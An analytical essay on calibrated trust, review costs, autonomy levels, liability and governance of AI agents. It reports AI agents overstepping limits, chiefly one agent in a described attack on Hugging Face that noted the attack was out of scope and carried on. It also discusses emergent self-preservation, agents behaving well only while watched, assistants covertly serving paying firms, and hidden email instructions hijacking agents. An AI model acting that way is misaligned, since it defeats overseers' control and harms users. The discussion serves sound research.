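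Trust should also vary from case to case. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance, but becomes useful once its users learn which kinds of case it gets right. Lee and See use three terms for this match between trust and capability. Trust is calibrated if its level corresponds to what the automation can do. It has good resolution if it changes noticeably when capability does, and it is specific if it distinguishes between the automation's functions and between different times. An employee who thinks the expense agent is "about 90 per cent reliable" may be right on average, but that belief won't help her if the agent handles nearly all domestic receipts correctly and fails on half the foreign ones.

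The aim is therefore to fit trust to the system better, which need not mean reducing it. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of its failures, compared with 19 per cent for the others. Lee and See treat the result as unexpected. One experiment cannot establish that trusting people supervise automation better, but this one counts against equating trust with gullibility.

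### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, argue that to merit trust, an AI assistant must be competent, meaning able to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned with the user's values and interests. They apply the same two criteria to the company that develops it. These criteria condense an older list by Mayer and colleagues, who named ability, benevolence and integrity as the qualities that make a person trustworthy. Manzini and colleagues group benevolence and integrity under alignment.

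Their example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but it is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for privileged access to her. It could pass every test of competence by reading her request correctly, finding rooms on the right dates and completing each booking without an error. It fails on alignment because the developer's income influences a choice that she believes depends only on her preferences. Making the assistant more capable would not help her, since it would also become better at steering her towards the paying hotels.

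The definition of misalignment that Shah and colleagues use would not cover this fault, because the holiday assistant does what its developer intended. The user would also have trouble noticing the fault, because she sees a decent hotel at a plausible price but not the cheaper one that the assistant passed over. Her trust grows as her good experiences accumulate. If the developer disclosed the arrangement, she might accept it in return for a free service, but she would then be trusting the assistant under a different contract.

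Manzini and colleagues use "justified" in a weaker sense than Jacovi and colleagues use "warranted". They call trust justified if the user's evidence gives her good reason for it. If she relies on a careful audit that later proves mistaken, her trust was justified even though the agent did not deserve it. This standard is more practical because users have to decide on the evidence they have, but it makes the quality of that evidence crucial.

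### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually have to ask people about it, but they can observe reliance directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice.

In a common experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI system's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only the questions on which the participant and the system at first disagreed and one of them was right. It uses two rates:

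- Relative AI reliance = (times the person rightly switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (times the AI was right and the person was wrong)
- Relative self-reliance = (times the person rightly kept their own answer) ÷ (times the person was right and the AI was wrong)

Underreliance is one minus relative AI reliance, and overreliance is one minus relative self-reliance. Suppose a participant disagrees with the system on 100 questions, and the system is right on 60 of them. If she switches to the system's answer on 45 of those 60, her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent and her underreliance is 25 per cent. If she keeps her own answer on 24 of the other 40, her relative self-reliance is 60 per cent and her overreliance is 40 per cent. Both numbers are necessary because a participant who always gave way to the system would have no underreliance but 100 per cent overreliance.

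These rates do not transfer neatly to agents, because the user of an agent seldom works out her own answer first. A workable substitute is to define overreliance as the share of an agent's wrong actions that the user lets through, and underreliance as the share of its correct actions that she blocks or redoes. Measuring either still requires knowing which actions were wrong. An experimenter who planted the errors knows this, but an office manager usually doesn't. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another option in the context of AI advice, which is to skip both rates and measure whether the person and the system together do better than the person alone.

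### When checking an action is worth the effort

Even a user with perfectly calibrated trust has to decide which actions to check. A simple model shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the chance that a review catches the error, and *c* the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time. A review saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays when

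*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The shopping assistant in the cheesecake example was about to buy a plane ticket. Suppose that 2 per cent of its purchases are wrong, that the ticket costs 800 dollars with no refund, and that the user would catch a wrong purchase nine times out of ten. Suppose also that a review takes one minute of her time, which is worth one dollar. Reviewing the ticket saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 800 = 14.40 dollars on average, so it is worth her time. For a five-dollar bag of flour with the same error rate, a review saves only 0.02 × 0.9 × 5 = 9 cents, so she should let the assistant buy the flour without a review and accept an average loss of 10 cents.

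Reviewing an action still leaves a risk of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, which for the ticket is 0.02 × 0.1 × 800 = 1.60 dollars. If the ticket were refundable and a mistake cost only a 50-dollar cancellation fee, the review would save 90 cents and no longer be worth a minute of her time.

The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It leaves out correct purchases that a reviewer blocks by mistake. It counts only losses that someone can price, and a user who applies it to her own wallet will miss harm to other people. An average is also a poor guide to losses too large for anyone to recover from.

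The chance of catching an error is the least stable of the four quantities, because it can fall as the user gets more approval requests. If she clicks through them so quickly that she would catch only one wrong ticket in 20, the review saves 80 cents, which is less than it costs. The remaining risk is 15.20 dollars, almost as high as with no review. Simply dropping the review would save her a minute but would not reduce the risk, so it is more sensible to improve the review or set a spending limit that doesn't depend on her attention.

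### Four ways of working with an agent

Systems differ in when they ask for a person's judgement. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes two examples. Magentic-UI, an open-source interface built on a Microsoft framework, lets users plan a task with the agent, share the work, approve actions and verify answers. KnowNo, a method for robots controlled by language models, has the robot estimate its uncertainty and ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold.

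Approving each action requires the least trust in the agent, but based on the model above, most reviews of grocery purchases would probably waste the shopper's time. An approval request may also leave out earlier steps that she needs to know about to judge it.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. A user would notice at once if a plan included "fly to Japan". But the agent writes the plan before it has read anything. When the expense agent had a hotel charge rejected, it had to take steps that no plan mentioned, and an instruction hidden in an email takes effect only after the user has approved the plan. Plan approval therefore works best if the agent has to ask the user again before departing from the plan.

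A user can watch an agent and interrupt it when necessary, without approving any of its actions. This suits slow work with visible intermediate results, such as a long report that she can read as it grows. It works poorly for a purchase that takes a second, because the money is gone before she can react. It also requires constant attention during long stretches when nothing goes wrong, and people can miss a problem even when they have plenty of time to interrupt, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did for a whole day.

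Letting the agent ask requires the least effort from the user, who hears from it only when it is unsure, but it depends on the agent knowing its own limits. KnowNo gives a statistical guarantee of how often the robot will complete its task, but such guarantees assume that new situations resemble those used to set the threshold. An agent that is confident but mistaken will not ask. A conflict of interest doesn't prompt a question either, because the agent can be certain about what to do, as the holiday assistant is about which hotel to book.

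Different parts of a task suit different modes. The shopper could approve the plan, let the agent buy groceries but have it ask about substitutions, and require approval for any payment over 50 dollars. The right combination depends on the agent's error rate for each kind of action, which a new user does not know.

### The three-pillar model

Cheng and colleagues propose that users should learn this gradually, and should give an agent more freedom only as evidence accumulates. Two of the three authors are at Stanford University and the third is at the company Inquiryon. The first of their model's three pillars is transparency, which means that the software around the agent records what the agent was set up to do, each step it took and every exchange with a person. The second is accountability, which means that people can trace each decision to its source. If a food-ordering agent overlooks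 a customer's allergy, the records should show whether the customer was unclear, the restaurant failed to check, or the model left the allergy out of its summary.

The third pillar is trustworthiness, which Cheng and colleagues base on human involvement. An organisation sets risk thresholds, and a person must approve any action that exceeds them, such as a large transaction. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is closer to control than to trustworthiness, because it limits the damage from a bad agent without improving the agent.

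This foundation supports four stages of increasing autonomy. An assisted agent makes recommendations, and a person decides. A collaborative agent shares decisions and work with people. Under supervised autonomy, the agent works alone on restricted tasks and people review the results. In the last stage, the agent acts independently while people set policies and audit records. A human authority must approve and document every increase in autonomy, and people continue to make spot checks afterwards.

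*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) presents a later version of the model, which calls the last stage "governed autonomy" and adds sample rules. A hard rule blocks an action, such as a payment above a set amount, or sends it to a person. A soft rule only raises a warning, for example about trading in volatile shares. The framework does not specify how many successful tasks or how low an error rate an agent needs for promotion, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it in production or compared it with alternatives.

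### Does a good record justify more autonomy?

The case for these stages rests largely on an analogy with automated driving. Early systems such as adaptive cruise control required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Later cars could park and change lanes while the driver stood ready to take over, and eventually some could drive themselves in most conditions. According to Cheng and colleagues, this slow progress let engineers find unusual cases and let the public learn when to rely on the technology. They expect agents to mature faster because digital feedback is quicker and the physical risks are lower.

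Past success supports trust, within limits. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, but add that a record justifies trust in future cases only if they resemble the past ones. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about people. A company may trust a gifted analyst with its technical work but not let him make the first call to an important customer.

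Driving fits this condition better than office work does. A car on a motorway repeats much the same task every day. An agent that has filed a thousand expense claims may next be asked to dispute a hotel bill, which calls for different abilities and puts different things at risk. The driving analogy therefore supports allowing an agent to do one kind of task under stated conditions, but not expanding its permissions in general.

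Even for one kind of task, the evidence accumulates slowly. After *n* independent tasks without an error, a user can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. In the plane ticket example, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 1 ÷ (0.9 × 800), or about 0.14 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below that threshold, the user would need a record of more than 2,100 ticket purchases without an error, and even thousands of successful grocery orders would add little to that evidence.

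The record may also look better than it should. Errors that the reviewer misses are logged as successes, so if she catches half of all errors, the agent appears to make half as many as it does. If a developer replaces the underlying model, the old record describes a different system. Attackers look for cases that earlier tasks did not cover. An agent that serves someone else's interests, or behaves well only while someone is watching, can keep a spotless record until people stop checking its work.

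The staged approach is still workable, but it needs changes to address these problems. An organisation can grant autonomy separately for each kind of action, withdraw it when the model or the tools change, and have an independent person re-examine a random sample of approved work. Giving an agent full access on the first day would be harder to defend. Supervised autonomy is the stage that deserves the most suspicion, since the pilots of the A320 and the crew of the Royal Majesty were also supervising systems that usually worked.

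Few users could collect 2,100 comparable cases, and none could tell from their own bookings whether a hotel had paid for its place. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the company that develops it, and oversight by third parties. They argue that design changes alone are not enough to justify trust.

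## The view that safety needs governance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on the model for safety in their March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email is an ordinary email that might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask her to click a link. The harm is on the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show to the model that writes the email. A model could be sure of refusing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including honest marketing.

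People who hold the governance view generalise from such cases. If the facts that make an action harmful lie outside the agent, some of the protection has to lie outside it too, in rules about who may use an agent for what and who pays when it does damage. Their argument has four premises:

- Whether an action is safe often depends on facts that the agent has no access to. This is an empirical claim.
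- People disagree about what an agent should be aligned with. The disagreement is an empirical matter, but the claim that developers have no right to settle it for everyone else is normative.
- Those who could prevent a harm often bear only part of its cost. This is empirical, and it varies from one market to another.
- Some person or organisation should answer for whatever an agent does. This is normative.

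Someone could accept every factual claim here and still reject the conclusion, for example because they think adults who choose to use a risky agent should bear the losses. The factual claims also fit some agents better than others. The argument gives little reason to regulate a programmer who runs an agent in a sandbox on her own files, because she knows the context, sets the aim and suffers any loss. It gives much more reason to regulate an agent that handles strangers' money.

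### What the model cannot see

Disinformation raises the same difficulty as phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise real news for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context. They therefore want most defences against misuse to sit where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Companies that host models can also review accounts after the fact, which is easier than judging one request at a time because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes at the attack itself.

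The essay is mainly about misuse, including misuse without malice, such as students having a model do their homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents, biases and prompt injections. They make exceptions for cases such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to produce them without further context.

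The premise about context is somewhat weaker for agents, because an agent may see more than a model that only writes text. If the same agent writes the email, builds the web page and collects the passwords, it has enough information to recognise the attack. But an attacker can divide the job among several agents so that none of them sees the whole attack, and an honest user's agent may still lack a crucial fact. The agent that bought the plane ticket to Japan could not look up whether its user was planning a trip.

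In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), Cullen O'Keefe agreed with a number of these points but objected to the blanket claim. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. In his view, choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and a slogan that excludes either is unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that aligning models is useless, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. O'Keefe's reply shows that safety can sometimes be a property of the model, but it does not refute the claims that a safe model is not enough and that anyone who calls a model safe must say what it is safe for. It makes sense to put each safeguard where the relevant information is. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions hidden in an email, because the model can read the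 email. But only the accounts department knows whether the company has already paid a hotel bill, so the check for duplicate payments belongs there.

### Safety as a property of whole systems

Safety engineers had made a similar argument about older technology. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because accidents can happen even when each component does what its designers specified. For example, an expense agent might approve every claim under a hundred dollars and rely on the accounting software to catch duplicates, while the accounting software skips the duplicate check for claims the agent has approved. Both would work as specified, but the company would pay some claims twice, and testing the agent alone would not reveal the fault.

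Leveson's remedy is control at every level. Legislators and regulators set limits on companies, managers set limits on daily operations, and lower levels report problems upward so that each level can adjust. Laws and company rules are therefore parts of the safety system, like brakes or sensors. But *Engineering a Safer World*, an online post that applies Leveson's ideas to AI and takes its title from her book, quotes her warning that standards can take years to develop or change, which may keep them behind current technology.

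Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that as more components of a system contain AI, the people who have to justify confidence in the system tend to shift their attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They think this is the wrong direction and that attention should move toward "safe use of AI" instead.

The organisation that uses an agent is part of the system too. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower if they had attended women's colleges. Terren blames the past hiring decisions it had learned from, and an employer that used it without meaningful oversight or a way for candidates to object. The example is less clear than he suggests, because a developer could have tested for this bias before selling the tool. His comparison of two deployers is more convincing. A multinational with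 its own lawyers and audit procedures may use the same product as a small recruitment platform with little capacity to supervise it. A test of the product would give the same result for both, but the multinational is much more likely to notice when it goes wrong.

### Aligned with what?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more generally against treating alignment as a complete solution. He claims first that alignment has no well-defined target, second that even if someone specifies one, nobody can give a general guarantee that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use, and third that a system that met its target could still contribute to serious harm through its interactions with other systems, people and institutions. Each later claim grants for the sake of argument what the previous one denied, so a critic who refutes one still has to answer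 the others.

Großmann supports his claim about the target partly by examining the word "misaligned". Some people use it for behaviour that departs from a stated target, whether or not harm follows, while others use it for anything that turns out badly. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, its action might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, people judging by results would reclassify the system as misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. Courts avoid this hindsight in negligence cases by asking what someone could have known at the time. Großmann wants people to judge alignment the same way, against a target fixed in advance.

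That advice clarifies the word but doesn't show that the goal is hopeless, since a developer can write a target down before release. Deciding what to write is harder. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. An agent that satisfies one of these can violate another. For example, the holiday assistant that favours hotels that pay follows its developer's instructions but acts against its user's interests. Großmann also cites results from social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences, according to which no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

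People who agree on the kind of target may still not know what it requires, because behaviour is incomplete evidence of what someone values and the effects of an action depend on facts about the world. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds. This may be harmless given what everyone knows. Later a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes dangerous. The example is a good reason not to define alignment by an action's consequences. Großmann instead recommends a definition based on what people knew at the time, and by that definition the help was still aligned.

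The values that AI systems are designed to follow also change over time. Views on speech or sexuality that were common decades ago may no longer be acceptable. AI systems may also cause such changes, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". If years of contact with agents made people more willing to let software decide things for them, developers would be measuring later agents against preferences that earlier agents had helped to form. Surveying those preferences more accurately would not show whether the change was for the better.

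Disagreement remains even when the task is narrow. Researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a language system's word associations deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to judge which link was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

The people who label training data make similar judgements in large numbers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls their latitude in deciding which of two responses is better "alignment discretion". It compares them to judges, who also apply abstract principles to particular cases, but finds that current methods leave the labellers' discretion excessive and unscrutinised. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which a process that looks principled creates a false sense of ethical compliance. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites recent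 findings that in a substantial portion of such labelling data, the stated principles conflict or favour neither response. A company can therefore publish its principles and still leave many of the decisions to contractors whom nobody has asked for reasons.

Together these arguments make a strong case against aligning an agent with "human values" as if there were one agreed set. They matter less for everyday errors. Without any theory of value, it is clear that a person buying ingredients for a cheesecake did not want a flight to Japan, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Disagreement over what an agent should aim for arises when its actions affect people with conflicting interests, such as a landlord and a tenant, or an employer and the staff whose messages the agent reads.

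### A fair process instead of the right values

Philosophers who work on alignment have an answer to this disagreement. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task is to identify fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling develop this idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They reject two popular alignment targets, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither gives enough guidance to an agent that works in many fields and affects several parties, and that neither offers those parties the right kind of justification. They propose that developers align AI with principles that come out of fair processes.

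Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem, from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right that the problem moves, but the new one is easier in an important respect, because people who lose a vote or a court case often accept the result because they had a hearing, even if they still think it is wrong. Societies also have long experience designing procedures and arguing about who may take part in them, whereas no society has ever agreed on a complete list of values.

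Gabriel and Keeling defend alignment against the charge that it has no target, but on their account alignment cannot be left to engineers, because no laboratory could supply the target alone. If principles are legitimate because of the process that produced them, someone has to convene that process, decide who is heard, and make developers use the result, and these are tasks of governance.

### When the instructions run out

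Agreement on principles would not settle how one party gets another to act on its behalf. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, hands work to an agent who has different information and perhaps different aims. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) analyses AI agents using this theory and the law that governs people who act for others.

His test case is a user who tells an agent to make 1 million dollars on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with 100,000 dollars. The user has limited ability to judge beforehand whether the agent can do this, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it made the money ethically. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, which customers it may target or how it may market to them. The agent may also favour the company that built it, and may pass work to other agents, which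 the user must then also control.

Employers manage human agents with pay, penalties and supervision, but Kolt doubts that these will work on software. A bonus motivates a salesman because he wants money, whereas a program does not want money and has nothing to lose from a fine. Developers could perhaps build agents that value their own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to control. Supervision is expensive when an agent works at great speed and scale, and relying on it too heavily defeats the purpose of delegating.

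Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they are not competent enough, whereas human agents more often do it because they are disloyal. A 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents complicates this contrast. Großmann describes an investigation of the attack by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One agent recorded that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Lack of skill doesn't explain that decision. Kolt's point about penalties still holds, since fining the agent would have achieved nothing.

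Penalties therefore have to reach people or companies, which is consistent with American common law. A leading 2006 summary of agency law states that a computer program cannot at present be a principal or an agent, and is an instrument of the person who uses it. This rules out holding the software liable, but does not determine whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay.

Kolt also warns that a perfectly loyal agent could harm others. An agent that runs an online shop might serve its owner well by charging some customers unfair prices or buying from suppliers that damage the environment. Kolt therefore wants agents to respect interests beyond their users' own. Better instructions or better obedience would not achieve this.

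In any case, nobody can write complete instructions. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, for example, does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Lawyers and economists call such agreements incomplete contracts because they do not cover every circumstance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that the reward functions used to train AI systems, which score each action in each situation, are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of everything, trying to do so takes a lot of effort, and they do not know how to turn some of what they value into a score. The paper calls misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

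They illustrate this with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its rewards depend only on the boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, and that a court would read a duty of ordinary care into the contract. Law and custom supply the terms missing from her contract.

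Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on outside norms in a similar way. They do not propose giving the agent a fixed list of norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. Nobody minds about the vase if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, but those patients may mind very much if the vase is sacred to them.

Their robot is simpler than current agents. An agent built on a model trained on large amounts of human text would probably avoid the vase, because that text includes many descriptions of people taking care around fragile things. But besides knowing the norm, the worker is guided by the consequences she expects if she breaks something, and both sides can turn to a neutral third party if they disagree about who was at fault. An agent faces nothing comparable unless a person or company is held responsible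 for the breakage.

### Who pays for a precaution?

Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on extra testing that would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Society would gain $4 million. But if the developer bears only 10 per cent of the harm, through lost customers and repairs, and the rest falls on users and strangers, the testing would save the developer only $0.5 million. The developer therefore does not pay for it. The managers may fully understand the danger, but paying for the testing would make their product more expensive than that of a competitor who did not.

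In general, if a precaution costs *C*, prevents expected harm *H*, and the developer bears a share *s* of that harm, it pays the developer to buy the precaution only when

*s* × *H* > *C*

In the example, *s* would have to exceed 20 per cent. Economists call the part of the harm that falls on others an externality. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, considers regulation especially important where markets do not make companies account for such harm.

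Liability changes *s*. Suppose victims can now claim their losses from the developer. Without the precaution, those losses average 4.5 million dollars. If victims recover a fraction *r* of them, the developer's expected cost is 0.5 + 4.5*r* million dollars. The table compares the 1 million dollar precaution with one that costs 4 million dollars and prevents the same harm, assuming the developer can buy only one.

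| Share of losses that victims recover | Developer's expected cost without a precaution | Worth paying 1 million? | Worth paying 4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 million dollars | No | No |
| 20 per cent | 1.4 million dollars | Yes | No |
| 80 per cent | 4.1 million dollars | Yes | Yes |
| All | 5 million dollars | Yes | Yes |

The cheaper precaution becomes worth buying for the developer once victims recover about 11 per cent of their losses, so even a liability rule that most victims fail to use could change the developer's decision. The 4 million dollar precaution would also benefit society, but the developer would buy it only if victims recovered about 78 per cent of their losses. Under a weak rule, developers therefore take cheap precautions but neglect expensive ones that would still be worth the money to society.

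Liability also fails when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. An expected harm of 5 million dollars might consist of a 1 per cent chance of a 500 million dollar disaster. A developer with assets of 60 million dollars can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is at most 0.6 million dollars, and it would skip the 1 million dollar precaution even under full liability. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if the insurer could tell which developers had taken the precaution and charged them less.

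It also matters who is liable. Suppose a deployer could prevent the same harm with an approval step that costs $200,000. If only the developer is liable, it might take the $1 million precaution instead, unless it could require the approval step by contract. Under a legal principle that Narayanan and Kapoor mention briefly, the law should place the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. This principle is difficult to apply to agents because that party may differ from case to case, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has a good understanding of how to divide liability for misuse.

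Kolt notes that liability serves to compensate people who have suffered harm as well as to create incentives. If the only available precaution cost 6 million dollars, then by the calculation above nobody should buy it to prevent 5 million dollars of harm, but the victims would still suffer that harm. The premise that someone should answer for an agent's actions implies that the victims have a claim. Whether they deserve compensation when the developer acted reasonably is a moral question that comparing costs cannot settle.

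Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post mainly about technical safety, accepts that technical means alone cannot deal with mass surveillance or with AI that strengthens authoritarian governments. Ordinary liability would also do little when the government using the system wants the result and controls the courts, so preventing these harms would require limits on the government's own power.

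### Can rules make an unreliable agent reliable?

An engineer may object that rules can assign blame for the damage an agent does, but only better engineering can prevent it. A fine does not correct a model's misreading of a receipt, and an agent that makes mistakes will keep making them after Parliament passes a law.

The objection is right that rules do not make an agent more reliable, but rules can reduce the harm its mistakes cause. Suppose again that 2 per cent of the shopping assistant's ticket purchases are wrong and that a ticket costs 800 dollars. Without any review, the average loss is 16 dollars per purchase. If a rule required airlines to let customers cancel within a day for 50 dollars, and the user noticed each mistake in time, the average loss would fall to 1 dollar at the same error rate. Rules can also bar an agent from tasks where its error rate is unacceptable, or require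 a spending limit that a deployer would otherwise have left out.

Over time, rules may also improve the agent, because a developer who has to pay for mistakes has a reason to spend more on preventing them. The effect depends on what the rules measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a finding from economics that paying teachers according to test scores can lead them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, if a regulator penalised developers only for failing a particular benchmark, developers would probably train for that benchmark.

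Badly designed rules can even discourage developers from looking for dangers in their own models. A developer that built the most powerful hacking test it could might find that criminals could use its model in the same way, and that it could not stop them. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such a developer is better off not finding out, and they want third parties to lead this kind of testing. A law that made developers liable only for known dangers would give them more reason not to look.

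The objection is strongest when no adequate precaution exists. If nobody knows how to make agents reliably resist hidden instructions, liability cannot produce that resistance, however high the damages. It can only make companies choose between paying for the harm, restricting what the agent may do, and keeping it off the market.

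## The view that fully autonomous agents should not be built

Some researchers think nobody should build certain agents, so they would not leave that choice to companies. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control a user gives an agent, the greater the risks to people. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents. They accept semi-autonomous agents, which people still partly control, but want developers to go no further.

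### A scale based on who controls the program

Feng and colleagues ranked agents by the role left to the user, while Mitchell and colleagues ranked them by how much of the running program the model controls. The last column of the table applies the scale from Mitchell and colleagues to the expense agent.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | The expense agent at this level |
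|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | Transcribes a receipt |
| Router | Which set path the program takes | How each path works | Sends a claim to the travel form or the equipment form |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run | Fills in the amount and date for a currency converter |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist | Reads the policy, corrects the claim and resubmits it |
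| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code | Nothing | Writes and runs its own program to get data out of the expense system |

To see what changes along this scale, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified 14 values that agents might serve or damage, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, and considered each value at every level. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist even in a simple processor. Many of them grow with autonomy, and compounding errors could lead a fully autonomous agent to act on an entirely fictional scenario. The benefits also grow for efficiency and a few other values.

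Security is the clearest reason for singling out the top level. At the four lower levels, developers control the code available to the agent, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may create a way to communicate with them that no developer foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues reached this judgement by reasoning and did not count incidents or test one agent at several levels of autonomy. Their appendix also places much of the danger one level below full autonomy, describing the interaction risks of multi-step agents as "impossible to predict or prevent". This is hard to reconcile with treating full autonomy as the point where the danger becomes unacceptable.

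### How misplaced trust makes other harms worse

Mitchell and colleagues describe a "snowball effect" in which trust in an unsafe agent leads to further harms. People are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right, and even more so if it has a humanlike manner. A user who trusts an agent gives it more personal information and more access. An attacker who then hijacks the agent and extracts confidential data can use it to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find other people to target.

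Suppose the shopping assistant completes 50 grocery orders correctly, and its user then trusts it enough to connect her email and bank account. Her trust doesn't cause an attack, but it increases the harm one can do. An attacker who could once have used a hidden instruction to spoil a grocery order can now use one to empty her account and reach everyone she writes to.

Researchers who want justified trust would give the user better evidence about the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues see no way to establish that an agent at the top of their scale, a fully autonomous one, is trustworthy. Restricting what an agent can do would still limit the harm if the user trusts it wrongly. Mitchell and colleagues do not show how often this sequence occurs, and the shopping example needs only a multi-step agent, which they would permit.

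### Do coding agents already cross the line?

The answer depends on which definition of full autonomy one uses. The paper's scale classes any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. The main text narrows this to systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), the blog post that preceded the paper, refers to code beyond a limited set of options that the developer controls.

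Coding agents such as Claude Code write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. By the wording of the scale, they already count as fully autonomous, as does any agent that writes three lines of code to add up receipts. Asking permission before each run would not change their classification, although Feng and colleagues would count it as a large reduction in autonomy.

Under the main text's wording, the same product can count as fully autonomous or not, depending on how it is set up. Claude Code's default permission requests and a sandbox are predefined constraints. A user who turns off the permission requests and runs the agent outside a sandbox, with access to her passwords and the internet, removes most of these constraints. The blog post's wording is stricter, because a sandbox limits what code can reach but not what code the agent may write. The user or an administrator,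 rather than the developer, also often sets the sandbox's limits.

The main text offers the most workable test, if "constraints" means limits enforced by something other than the agent. A stated scope alone would not count, since the OpenAI agent in the attack on Hugging Face knowingly exceeded its own. On this reading, some coding agents in use in 2026 count as fully autonomous, but it makes more sense to classify each installation than each product.

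Mitchell and colleagues respond to the charge of vagueness by arguing that clearer levels would reduce confusion about agents. That is a fair reason to have a scale, but their scale would need to record both who writes the code and who enforces the limits.

### Intelligence without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry more about the goals a very capable agent might have than about who writes its code. Developers train models to imitate people and to earn rewards, and either method can produce goals that nobody intended. Self-preservation is a likely one, because an agent can't achieve its other goals once it is switched off. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how probable a catastrophe is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should not run experiments that might cause extreme harm when the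 likelihood of that harm is unknown.

In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals of its own. Removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. A narrow system, such as one that only drives a car, has limited intelligence and may be safe enough to use. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have general intelligence but no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities.

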